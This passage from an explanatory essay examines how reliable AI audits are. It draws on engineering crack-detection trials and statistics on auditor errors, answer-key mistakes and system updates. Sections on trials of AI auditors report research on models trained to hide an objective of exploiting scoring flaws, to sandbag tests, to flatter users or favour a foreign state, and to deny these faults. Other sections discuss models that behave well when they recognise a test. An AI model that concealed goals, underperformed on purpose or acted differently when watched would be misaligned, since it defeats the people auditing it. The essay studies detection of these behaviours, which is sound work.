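Unpublished questions avoid much of this problem, but their answers can still be wrong. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked experts in theoretical physics for 50 research calculations whose answers were not publicly available. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. With web search, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave the right final answer to 49 of the 50. Chandra and colleagues warn that undetected ambiguities in the questions could have caused errors in the scores.

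Errors in an answer key matter more as systems get better. Suppose 4% of the reference answers are wrong, and a wrong reference answer never matches a system's answer. If a system is right 98% of the time, 6% of its answers will be marked wrong, and about two thirds of those will actually be right. If a system is right 54% of the time, 48% of its answers will be marked wrong, and only about one in 22 of those will be right. An auditor could use the key for years on weak systems without noticing a problem, then find that most of the apparent faults in a strong system were errors in the key.

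*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) describes how physicists separated these errors in several leading benchmarks. Each physicist checked problems in their own subfield, first asking whether each problem was well posed and its reference answer correct. If not, they recorded a benchmark error. Otherwise they decided whether the model or the grader had made the mistake. For two of the benchmarks, they repaired faulty problems where they could, for example by adding a missing condition.

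An auditor who rechecks only the answers marked wrong will find mistakes that lowered the score but none that raised it. A wrong answer could be marked correct if the person who wrote the key had made the same mistake. This is unlikely when the answer is a long number that nobody could guess, but some of Chandra and colleagues' experts used AI tools to help solve their own problems. If an expert's tool and the system under test made the same error, the wrong answer would match the key and be marked correct.

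Better answer keys reduce these risks but do not remove them. Chandra and colleagues turned formulas into numerical answers, partly to avoid relying on an AI model to judge whether two formulas were equivalent. But after the final runs, they found two questions that did not fully specify their conventions. They adjusted the key to accept the conventions that the tested systems had chosen, so a later system that made another reasonable choice might still lose marks. *MedPhysBench* computes its reference answers with code that follows the official protocols. This prevents slips in individual calculations, but an error in the code could affect every question of the same type.

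*TheoPhysEval* may also become less reliable over time. Anyone can now download the problems, and one of the solutions appeared in the literature after the experiments. Future high scores could reflect training on the problems as well as skill in physics.

### Systems that recognise a test

AI models may behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. If a faulty system behaves well whenever it recognises a test, every auditor who uses similar tests will miss the fault. Running more of those tests, or hiring another firm to run them, would not solve the problem. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) lists test awareness among the things evaluators should report, along with gaming and the leakage of test questions into training data.

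### How often two organisations run the same test

Reuel and colleagues also collected more than 100,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. Published scores therefore provide very few pairs of results for estimating the error correlation ρ.

Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases. Some of that difference may come from the test settings, since 96.5% of all results lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce them. The disagreements are useful because they show that at least one score does not apply under the other tester's conditions. Agreement in the other 48.1% of cases is harder to interpret, because two organisations that used the same leaked questions and the same faulty answer key would get similar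 scores that were both wrong.

Readers cannot tell whether two auditors shared a blind spot without knowing what access each had, and the auditors' own reports usually give little information about it. *Audit Cards* scored 20 reports on leading AI systems from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive). The reports averaged 0.35 for describing the auditor's access to the system and 0.15 for explaining how the auditor was chosen and paid.

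### Updates between audits

A bridge inspector who returns after a year finds the same bridge, slightly older. An AI auditor may find a system that the developer has changed many times. Suppose the same auditor scores a system twice, with a bias of typically 6 points and a random error of typically 8, as in the earlier example. Each update in between moves the true score by typically 4 points, up or down. The operator wants to know the system's present score and gives the older audit whatever weight produces the most precise estimate:

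| Updates between the audits | Best weight for the older audit | Typical error of the combined score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 8.2 |
| 6 | 29% | 9.0 |
| 12 | 20% | 9.3 |
| 24 | 13% | 9.6 |

The new audit alone is typically off by 10 points. If the developer updates the system every month, adding last year's audit reduces that error by only 0.7 points. The updates make the old result less relevant, but they don't remove the auditor's bias, which affects both scores.

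Updates can also undo the benefit of requiring two passes. In the earlier pass-or-fail example, two passes from independent auditors lowered the chance of a fault to 0.09, so the operator could deploy. If an update between the audits introduces a fault into 30% of sound systems, the chance of a fault after the second pass is 0.22. That is above the operator's limit of 0.2, so it should withhold the system.

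The chatbots were changing while people tested their answers about voting. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (14 October 2026) describes further work on Claude's election safeguards. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* announced that ChatGPT would display voting information from its partner Democracy Works, starting in the autumn. Microsoft told NPR that it had improved Copilot's answers about elections. The October error rates may therefore have been out of date by election day, even if the nonprofit measured them perfectly.

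Repeating a test with the same method makes such changes easier to see. Over the whole study, the chatbots had cited social media slightly more often than campaign websites. In October, they cited campaign websites about two and a half times as often as social media. A constant bias in how the nonprofit counted citations would mostly cancel out when comparing the two results. The cause of the shift is less clear, because the websites also change as an election approaches.

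More frequent tests can narrow down when a change happened. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) put the same questions to a dozen models almost every day from July 2024. Fortune (2025) reports that the models' descriptions of candidates shifted, possibly in response to news. After Kamala Harris replaced Joe Biden as the Democratic candidate, Biden's scores fell for almost every adjective except "incompetent". The researchers caution that other factors could explain such shifts. A yearly audit would show only the total change and even less about its cause.

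*Audit Cards* recommends that auditors state in advance what would make their findings obsolete, such as substantial further training or a change in the system's components, and whether they will repeat the evaluation. Brundage and colleagues propose that findings expire automatically when a main assumption behind them no longer holds. They would combine thorough periodic audits of slow-changing things, such as a company's management, with reviews after major releases or incidents and automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest. An operator would then know when to stop relying on an old passing result. But if the monitoring used the same tests as the audits, it would repeat their errors more often.

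### Assurance levels and the White House deadline

Brundage and colleagues also propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit can justify. At AAL-1, the lowest, auditors examine a particular system over a limited period and rely heavily on information from the company. Brundage and colleagues consider this current best practice and recommend it as a baseline for all developers of the most capable AI. At AAL-2, their near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors see more confidential information, depend less on the company's statements and consider risks across the whole organisation. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors would verify the company's claims continuously and could rule out any significant deception.

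None of the eight principles in the proposal's executive summary concerns errors that auditors share. The higher levels would still reduce one source of these errors, because auditors who inspect a company's training data themselves may find mistakes in the company's description of it that they would otherwise all repeat. Brundage and colleagues also recommend rules against shopping for a favourable auditor, which would reduce the kind of pressure to be lenient that affected auditors in Gujarat.

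Brundage and colleagues also want audits to follow a standard process with automated, reproducible steps wherever possible. This would make results from different firms easier to compare, but a flaw in the standard steps would affect all the firms. The proposal also lets auditors choose their own methods and measures, which should make their errors less alike. An assurance level describes the depth of a single audit, so a second audit at AAL-2 could add almost as much as an independent one or hardly anything.

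The companies facing the White House deadline have made a much less detailed commitment. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a December 2026 Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, gives the terms that OpenAI, Anthropic and four other companies accepted. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team and "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by the same date. Stan notes that the pledges are voluntary and that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

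Neither account mentions auditors' error rates, a second auditor to check the first, or whether several companies may hire the same firm. The last point could matter a great deal. Suppose all six companies' systems have the same kind of fault, and an auditor misses it 30% of the time. If one firm audits all six and either finds the fault in every system or misses it in every system, there is a 30% chance that nobody finds it. If six firms with independent errors audit one system each, the chance is less than 0.1%. But if one such fault in ten escapes every firm because they all use the same test questions, hiring six firms cannot bring the chance below 10%.

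## Measuring auditors' errors on systems with known faults

The chance that several audit firms all miss the same fault depends on how often each firm misses faults and how often their misses coincide. Ordinary audit reports don't contain these rates, because nobody knows which faults the systems actually have. Engineers measure them in blind trials, in which inspectors examine cracked specimens without being told where the cracks are. AI researchers have begun to run similar trials on models in which they planted a fault.

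### Trials on known cracks

The US Federal Aviation Administration keeps 43 aluminium panels for trials of crack detection. The panels replicate a riveted joint in an airliner's skin, and some of the rivet heads hide fatigue cracks 0.4 to 20 mm long. *Detection Reliability for Small Cracks Beneath Rivet Heads* (Spencer, 1998) reports eight trials of eddy-current instruments, which induce currents in the metal and detect how cracks disturb them. Earlier reports had described four of the instruments as capable of detecting a 1 mm crack. In the blind trials, their probabilities of detecting a crack that size were 23%, 67%, 74% and 88%, at a false-alarm rate below 1%.

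To get a detection curve from such a trial, engineers fit a line to the signals from the cracked rivets:

log(signal) = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × log(crack length) + random error

Engineers then set an alarm threshold that signals from uncracked rivets rarely exceed. Suppose the signal is proportional to crack length, a 1 mm crack typically produces a signal at the threshold, and the random error in the signal's natural logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.4. The chance that the signal exceeds the threshold is 50% at 1 mm, 84% at 1.5 mm and 96% at 2 mm. If inspectors report only hits and misses, engineers fit a similar curve to those results.

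A crack's length is not always the right measure of size for predicting whether inspectors will find it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gave teams of inspectors camera images of specimens with known cracks. According to the NRC's *Reliability Assessment of Remote Visual Examination*, the width of a crack's opening affected detection much more than its length did.

A curve applies only to the conditions of the trial. AFGROW's *Design of NDI Capability Demonstrations*, part of a handbook on aircraft damage, advises engineers to match the real inspection as closely as possible. It warns that machined notches are poor substitutes for fatigue cracks in surface eddy-current inspections. Spencer notes that most of the panel trials involved one person with one instrument, although differences between inspectors are a major source of variation.

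Inspectors who train on an unrealistic specimen can miss flaws in real equipment. In 2012, inspectors at the North Anna nuclear plant in Virginia missed at least five flaws in a steam generator. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Inspections* attributes the misses to differences between the generator and the mock-up they had trained on.

### The 90/95 standard

The US Air Force prefers to estimate the whole detection curve, while NASA tests its contractors on cracks of a single size, according to AFGROW. A common requirement in single-size tests, known as 90/95, is 95% confidence that an inspector finds at least 90% of such cracks. An inspector can meet it by finding 29 cracks out of 29, as ASTM's *Quantifying Probability of Detection (POD) Using the Binomial Distribution* explains. An inspector who really finds 90% of cracks would get a perfect score with probability

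0.9²⁹ = 0.047

An inspector who detects 90% of cracks has just under a 5% chance of finding all 29 in a test, so a perfect score is good evidence that the inspector's true rate is above 90%. With 28 cracks the probability would be 5.2%, slightly above the 5% limit. An inspector who misses one crack needs a test with 46 cracks to meet the same standard.

The test is hard even for good inspectors. Someone who finds 95% of cracks has a 23% chance of finding all 29, and someone who finds 98% has a 56% chance. Retakes make it easier for weaker inspectors to pass. An inspector who finds exactly 90% and takes the test five times has a 21% chance of passing at least once.

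The calculation also assumes 29 separate cracks. AFGROW stresses that inspecting *n* cracks *k* times each is not equivalent to inspecting *n* × *k* different cracks. Suppose an inspector always finds 70% of the cracks of a certain size and never finds the other 30%. If the inspector looks at one crack 29 times, the chance of finding it every time is 70%. With 29 different cracks, the chance of finding them all is about 0.003%.

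False alarms also matter, because an inspector who reports a crack everywhere will find all 29. In the small trial reported in *Effect of Feedback and Variation on Inspection Reliability*, Virkkunen, Haapalainen and colleagues (2017) had to exclude one of nine trainees, who had made 1,290 false calls. Among the trainees who saw their hits and misses after each image, most improved. Virkkunen and colleagues note that inspectors rarely get such feedback at work, and that qualified inspectors often fail when they retake the test. One good result therefore does not guarantee an inspector's performance for years afterwards.

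### Whether a second look is independent

If an inspector finds 90% of cracks, two independent looks would find 99%. Statistical Engineering's *Repeated Inspections* says instead that repeating an inspection shows how consistent it is but does not improve the chance of detection. That is correct if the inspector misses the same cracks every time. If the correlation ρ between misses is 0.36, two looks find about 96%.

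An early trial of an automated eddy-current system for turbine engine disks came close to the pessimistic case. Testers inspected each specimen twice with one probe and once with another. AFGROW reports that the variation between repeated inspections with the same probe was negligible compared with the variation from changing and recalibrating probes. The testers later used a third probe instead of using the first one twice, because the repeat inspections had added so little information.

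Jung and colleagues tested repeated eddy-current inspections on a titanium alloy plate with simulated cracks. In their earlier conference paper, they found that the benefit of repetition differed from what full independence would predict. They consider inspections independent if an automated system performs them or if the second inspector does not know the first result. This definition is too broad, because hiding the first result keeps it from influencing the second inspector but does not make a hard-to-see crack easier to see. The engine-disk system was automated, but its results still depended on the probe.

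Review by a second analyst seemed to reduce false alarms in the NRC's trials, but the NRC cautions that the study was not designed to measure the benefit of using several inspectors.

Engineers can use such data to calculate the value of future inspections. *Preposterior Analysis Considering Uncertainties and Dependencies of Information Relevant to Structural Performance* (2021) does part of this for gas turbine parts. It uses data from a US military handbook on detection trials to examine how dependence between inspection results affects what engineers learn about a part's condition.

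### Trials of AI auditors

In the best-known trial of AI auditors, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue the objective of exploiting flaws in how it was scored, and to conceal that objective. Four teams of people then investigated the model without knowing its objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams found it.

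Three of the four teams succeeded, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 99% for the true success rate. If each team had a 19% chance of success, three or more would succeed 2.5% of the time, and if each had a 99.4% chance, three or fewer would succeed 2.5% of the time. The interval does not cover uncertainty about other faults, because all four teams examined the same model.

Such trials are hard to repeat with people. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a trial with ten models, some of which deliberately underperformed on tests. Only one team tried to identify them, and it could not repeat the exercise once it knew the answers, so the researchers could not estimate a detection rate. Some methods looked promising afterwards, but the people using them already knew which models were underperforming.

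Sheshadri and colleagues avoided this problem by using an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the auditor. They planted 14 behaviours in versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattering users, inventing citations or secretly favouring Russia's interests. They used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to train the model not to confess, which gave 56 models. The agent examined every model 16 times with each set of tools, starting afresh each time. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any was right.

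| Agent's tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus batches of text for the model to complete | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus summaries of tests by Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus a method that pushes the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

Extra tools could make the auditing agent worse. Models altered by the honesty method often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent followed these false leads. How the researchers trained a model affected the agent's success about as much as the choice of tools. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest.

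All 56 models had a planted fault, so these rates don't show how often the agent would report a fault in a sound model. The ten guesses make this a serious gap. Statistical Engineering's *mh1823 Algorithms* notes that the US military handbook for crack-detection trials covers the trade-off between detection and false alarms. An equivalent AI trial would include unaltered models and count the faults reported in them.

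### The same agent makes the same misses

Repeated runs on known faults can reveal ρ directly. With ordinary chat, the agent found one behaviour (withholding information that might lead to harm to animals) in 60 of 64 runs, but another (agreeing with users who are wrong) in only 17 of 64. Such a large difference would be practically impossible if both were equally hard to find.

If a model has one of these two faults, each equally likely, the correlation between the agent's misses in two runs on that model is about 0.47.

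| Runs | Chance that every run misses the fault | The same chance if runs were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 27% | 16% |
| 5 | 11% | 1% |

This treats all four models with the same behaviour as equally difficult. The two behaviours also differ unusually sharply, so the correlation across all 14 behaviours could be quite different.

The agent with Petri's summaries had a different pattern, finding the animal-welfare behaviour in 37 of 64 runs and the excessive agreement in 41. On these two faults, one run with ordinary chat and one with Petri would both miss 15% of the time, compared with 27% for two chat runs. Two Petri runs would do about as well, but Petri had a lower success rate than ordinary chat over the full set of faults.

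Each set of tools had 896 runs, but the trial included only 14 kinds of fault, and an auditor wants to know the chance of finding a new kind. If success rates typically differ by 30 percentage points from one kind to another, an average over 14 of them is typically off by about 8 points. If the runs were independent, a 35.5% success rate would typically be off by only 1.6 points. More runs on the same models would not reduce the 8-point error.

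### Planted faults and natural ones

Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their narrow training changes only a small part of the model, whereas natural faults may be more diffuse. Some methods of planting also leave clues. *Believe It or Not* (2025) trained models on documents that described false facts as surprising, and found that asking whether a model had any "surprising beliefs" often exposed the false fact. An auditor who learned this trick would do well in the trial but might gain nothing on a real system.

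In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an AI agent audited models with planted gender or racial biases. Its success correlated strongly (0.79) with how often a model put its bias into words. Researchers can therefore raise or lower an auditor's apparent detection rate by changing how they build the test models.

Other evidence supports the opposite conclusion. *DataTrace* (2026) used 258 cases with artificial faults and ten real incidents to test AI agents that trace data errors to their source.

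| Agent's model | Found artificial faults | Found real faults |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 43% | 70% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 45% |
| GPT-4o mini | 11% | 10% |

The two stronger agents did better on real faults than on planted ones. All three agents ranked in the same order on both, but that would happen by chance one time in six. The real faults came from entirely different families, so the detection rates are not directly comparable. These were faults in data rather than in AI models, but the result is a reason to distrust detection rates from planted faults even when the ranking of auditors stays the same.

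Trials could include natural faults that a developer has found and confirmed, using a copy of the system saved before the repair. These faults would still be a biased sample, because it would exclude faults that nobody can find.

### A repeat-audit trial

A trial on real systems can measure part of an auditor's bias even if nobody knows their true condition. Two auditors each examine the same set of systems twice, and the developers keep those versions unchanged. Each reported score then has four parts:

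reported score = true score + error common to both auditors + auditor's own persistent error + random error

The two rounds by one auditor have the first three parts in common. Scores from different auditors have only the first two. Covariance measures how far two sets of scores vary together, and if the four parts are unrelated it equals the variance of whatever the scores have in common. Therefore:

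variance of an auditor's own persistent error = covariance between that auditor's rounds − covariance between auditors

In the earlier example of averaged scores, the bias had a variance of 36 and the random error a variance of 64. We assume here that 16 of the 36 comes from errors that both auditors make, the other 20 comes from each auditor's own habits, and the systems' true scores have a variance of 100.

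| Comparison | Covariance |
|---|---|
| One auditor's two rounds | 100 + 16 + 20 = 136 |
| Two different auditors | 100 + 16 = 116 |
| Difference | 20 |

The difference of 20 means each auditor's own persistent error is typically about 4.5 points. Leniency that an auditor applies equally to every system does not affect the covariances, but comparing the two auditors' average scores would show which is more lenient.

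The trial needs many systems. With 50, the estimate of 20 would typically be off by about 11, and with 200, by about 6. Using 200 systems would require 800 audits, which is impractical for large investigations by people but feasible for automated ones. Sheshadri and colleagues' agent completed 896 runs with each set of tools.

The second round must also be done afresh, because a person who remembers the first audit may copy its conclusions and make the persistent error look larger than it is. The firm could send a different team, and the trial would then measure errors that persist across its teams. The interval between rounds also matters because an error that persists from one day to the next may not persist until next year's audit.

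### Errors common to all auditors

The covariance of 116 between auditors combines real differences between the systems with errors that both auditors make. Without knowing the true scores, nobody can tell how much comes from each. These two cases would produce the same data:

| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of true scores | 100 | 66 |
| Variance of the common error | 16 | 50 |
| Covariance between auditors | 116 | 116 |
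| Error correlation ρ between auditors | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| Limit on the effective number of audits | 6.3 | 2.7 |

Hiring many auditors is worth more than twice as much in the first case as in the second, and adding more auditors or rounds to the trial would not show which case applies.

When a system's faults are known, analysts can subtract its true score from each auditor's score before comparing auditors, and any remaining covariance comes from shared errors. An independent measurement, such as the back-checks in Gujarat or an inspector's visit to a turbine blade, can replace the known score if it does not share the auditors' errors. The most informative trial would therefore mix ordinary systems with some whose faults are known, without telling the auditors which are which.

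### Audits that can stop at any time

Auditors often choose the next test based on the last result and stop when they think they have seen enough. This can make ordinary statistics misleading, as with the inspector who retakes the 29-crack test. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that allows auditors to work this way.

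The method works like a series of bets. Suppose a system is supposed to answer correctly at least 90% of the time for every sizeable group of questions. The auditor starts with a stake of 1 and bets that some group has an accuracy of only 70%. Each wrong answer multiplies the stake by 0.3/0.1 = 3, and each correct one by 0.7/0.9 = 0.78, so three wrong answers at the start would raise the stake to 27. If the true accuracy is 90%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 0.78 = 1, so the auditor cannot expect to gain. The chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, whichever questions the auditor picks and whenever they stop.

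Zhou and colleagues tested the method on an AI system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human labels 88% of the time, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% depending on the category. The automated auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories. In a separate simulation, an auditor told in advance where the fault was needed only 15 to 25 observations.

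The guarantee covers sampling error but assumes that each answer is scored correctly. If the system is right 95% of the time but the grader rejects one correct answer in five, the measured accuracy is 76%. The stake then grows until it reaches 20, typically after about 40 questions, and the audit will almost certainly report a failure that does not exist. If the system is right only 70% of the time and the grader accepts 80% of its wrong answers, the measured accuracy is 94%. The stake then tends to shrink, so the audit is likely to miss the fault.

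The value of a pass also depends on how well the auditor searches. The second test in Zhou and colleagues' method checks whether the auditor has failed to find a fault within a set budget. In their simulations, auditors who followed a fixed plan often passed faulty systems. The calculation was valid because the systems had passed those particular audits, but Zhou and colleagues warn that people may mistake such a pass for evidence that the system is sound. They leave measuring the quality of auditors to future work.

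Trials on systems with known faults could measure a grader's errors and allow the auditor to correct for bias. If a trial shows that the grader rejects one correct answer in five and never accepts a wrong one, the auditor can lower the pass mark from 90% to 72%. A system that is right 95% of the time would then pass with a measured score of 76%. The correction would fail if the grader made different mistakes on the real system than in the trial.
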